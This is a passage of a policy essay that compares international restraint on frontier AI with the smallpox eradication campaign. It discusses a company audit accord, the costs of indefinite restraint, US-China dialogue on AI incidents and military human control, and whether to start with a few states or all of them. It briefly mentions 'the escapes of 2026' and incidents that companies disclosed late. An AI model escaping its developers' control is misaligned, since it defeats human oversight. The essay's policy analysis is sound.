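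The companies will also hire their own auditors, whereas the WHO's smallpox commissions chose which places to visit and could tell a country to search again. Audits of company accounts involve the same conflict of interest, but the law sets their standards and punishes fraud. The accord has no legal backing of this kind. It could still be useful to companies that want to be careful, because internal teams miss things, as the escapes of 2026 showed.

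The accord does not bind anyone who hasn't signed it. All the signatories are American, so the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are outside it. Nvidia's signature could matter for checking chips, since the company sells most of the advanced ones, but none of the milestones CNA lists concerns Nvidia's customers.

### An effort with no last case

Countries could stop paying for the smallpox campaign after the last case, but restraint on AI would have to continue indefinitely because people would still know how to build a dangerous system.

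This changes each participant's calculation. In the earlier example in which vaccination cost 3 per head, the last country preferred a single payment of 2.4 to losses worth 59 today. If the virus could never die out and the country had to pay 2.4 every year, those payments would be worth 80 today, so it would choose control over elimination. It would keep paying only if it expected the effort to end within a little over 40 years.

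Restraint might end in stages, because the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises as research advances. Members would give up less under an agreement to delay a capability until they could control it than under a permanent ban. But somebody would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough, and each developer would be tempted to say they were.

Limits on AI would also become harder to enforce over time, while the smallpox campaign's work became more concentrated as the number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 to none. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling tenfold every two years, a system that costs $1 billion to train now will cost $10 million in four years. More organisations could then break the agreement, and its members would have to monitor more of them for the same benefit. The closest working model is nuclear inspection, which the IAEA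 has done for about six decades without expecting to finish. Governments have paid for it all that time, whereas most countries lost interest in smallpox after five or six years. But the IAEA monitors material that is scarce and hard to make, unlike software.

### Washington and Beijing

Smallpox eradication had two rival sponsors, each with its own reasons to help. In 2026 the United States and China began to talk about AI on something like those terms:

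- September: The two countries' trade negotiators discuss AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- 25–26 September: After a summit in Washington, both governments announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.
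- Early November: Bessent says that the two sides also expect to compare methods of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- 19 November: Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen. Xi calls for AI to remain always under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.
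- 20 November: Bessent says the presidents agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit produced no formal agreement on AI. By early December the dialogue had produced little more in writing. The Chinese text had promised another exchange in November. The press had not reported a formal session, though officials may have met without announcing it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

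Bessent is the main source for the military understanding. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much a human must do. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which sounds broader than what Bessent described. A rule that only humans may start a major attack has some of the simplicity of the eradication campaigns' target of zero cases. But outsiders could not tell from the attack itself whether a commander had made the decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

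So far, the United States and China have agreed only on things that reduce neither country's capabilities. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with their competition for AI supremacy, and the new chip rule came three days before the presidents met. Smallpox eradication didn't change the balance of power either, but restraint on frontier AI would, so the parallel is weakest where an agreement would matter most. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade.

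An incident channel between two countries fits the smallpox precedent better. Each country gains from the other's warnings even if they agree on nothing else, much as neighbours of an infected country gained from its case reports. The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify the WHO once it has judged that an event may be an international emergency. Neither country has announced a similar deadline for AI. A government can also only report incidents it knows about, and American companies took weeks or months to disclose several of the 2026 incidents. It may also withhold what it knows, as the Soviet Union did with the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk while it was donating vaccine to the campaign.

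Ten weeks is too little time to judge the dialogue. Seven years passed between the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox and Johnson's decision to support it. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue. The two at least have regular reasons to meet, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

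### Starting with every state or with a few

China's official position is that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The case for including every country from the start is partly about fairness, because AI will affect countries that have no AI developers. Those countries are also more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Kano's refusal of polio vaccination showed what can happen when people distrust those who run a programme.

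There are also practical reasons to include every country. A developer could move to a country outside the agreement, and companies can already rent chips in third countries, which is why the American rule of 16 November exists. As training gets cheaper, some states that cannot build a dangerous system today will be able to, and it would be easier to bring them in before they have anything to give up.

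Supporters of starting with a few states reply that only a few are now able to break an agreement, and that a small group can agree much more easily. If each country is 99 per cent likely to do its part, the chance that all do is about 95 per cent with five countries and 15 per cent with 190. A universal treaty would also need the United States, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, so he may find a deal with Xi more acceptable than one at the UN.

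If only a few states take part, it matters a great deal which ones they are. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Allies trust one another enough to share secrets and inspect one another's data centres, so they could begin soon. But the project would leave out China, whose government might see it as an attempt to win the race. A group chosen by capability would have to include both the United States and China from the start, and would find it much harder to check on its members.

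The smallpox campaign combined universal participation with leadership by a small group of countries. Every member of the World Health Assembly could vote on the goal, while the Soviet Union, the United States and a few other donors provided most of the outside help. The universal vote of 1959 achieved little until the donors came in, and the donors could not have sent teams to so many countries on behalf of a small group alone. For AI, the sponsors' participation is more urgent, because they are also the countries most able to undermine an agreement today. The United States and China could restrain most frontier AI development without anyone else, whereas a treaty among all the other states would restrain almost none of it.

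Starting small would therefore accomplish more at first, provided the agreement expanded quickly. Belfield notes that the international nuclear regime took decades to build. If training costs fall as fast as Ho and colleagues assume, an AI agreement that grew at that pace would still be recruiting members long after states that had never joined, and perhaps private groups, could build a dangerous system.
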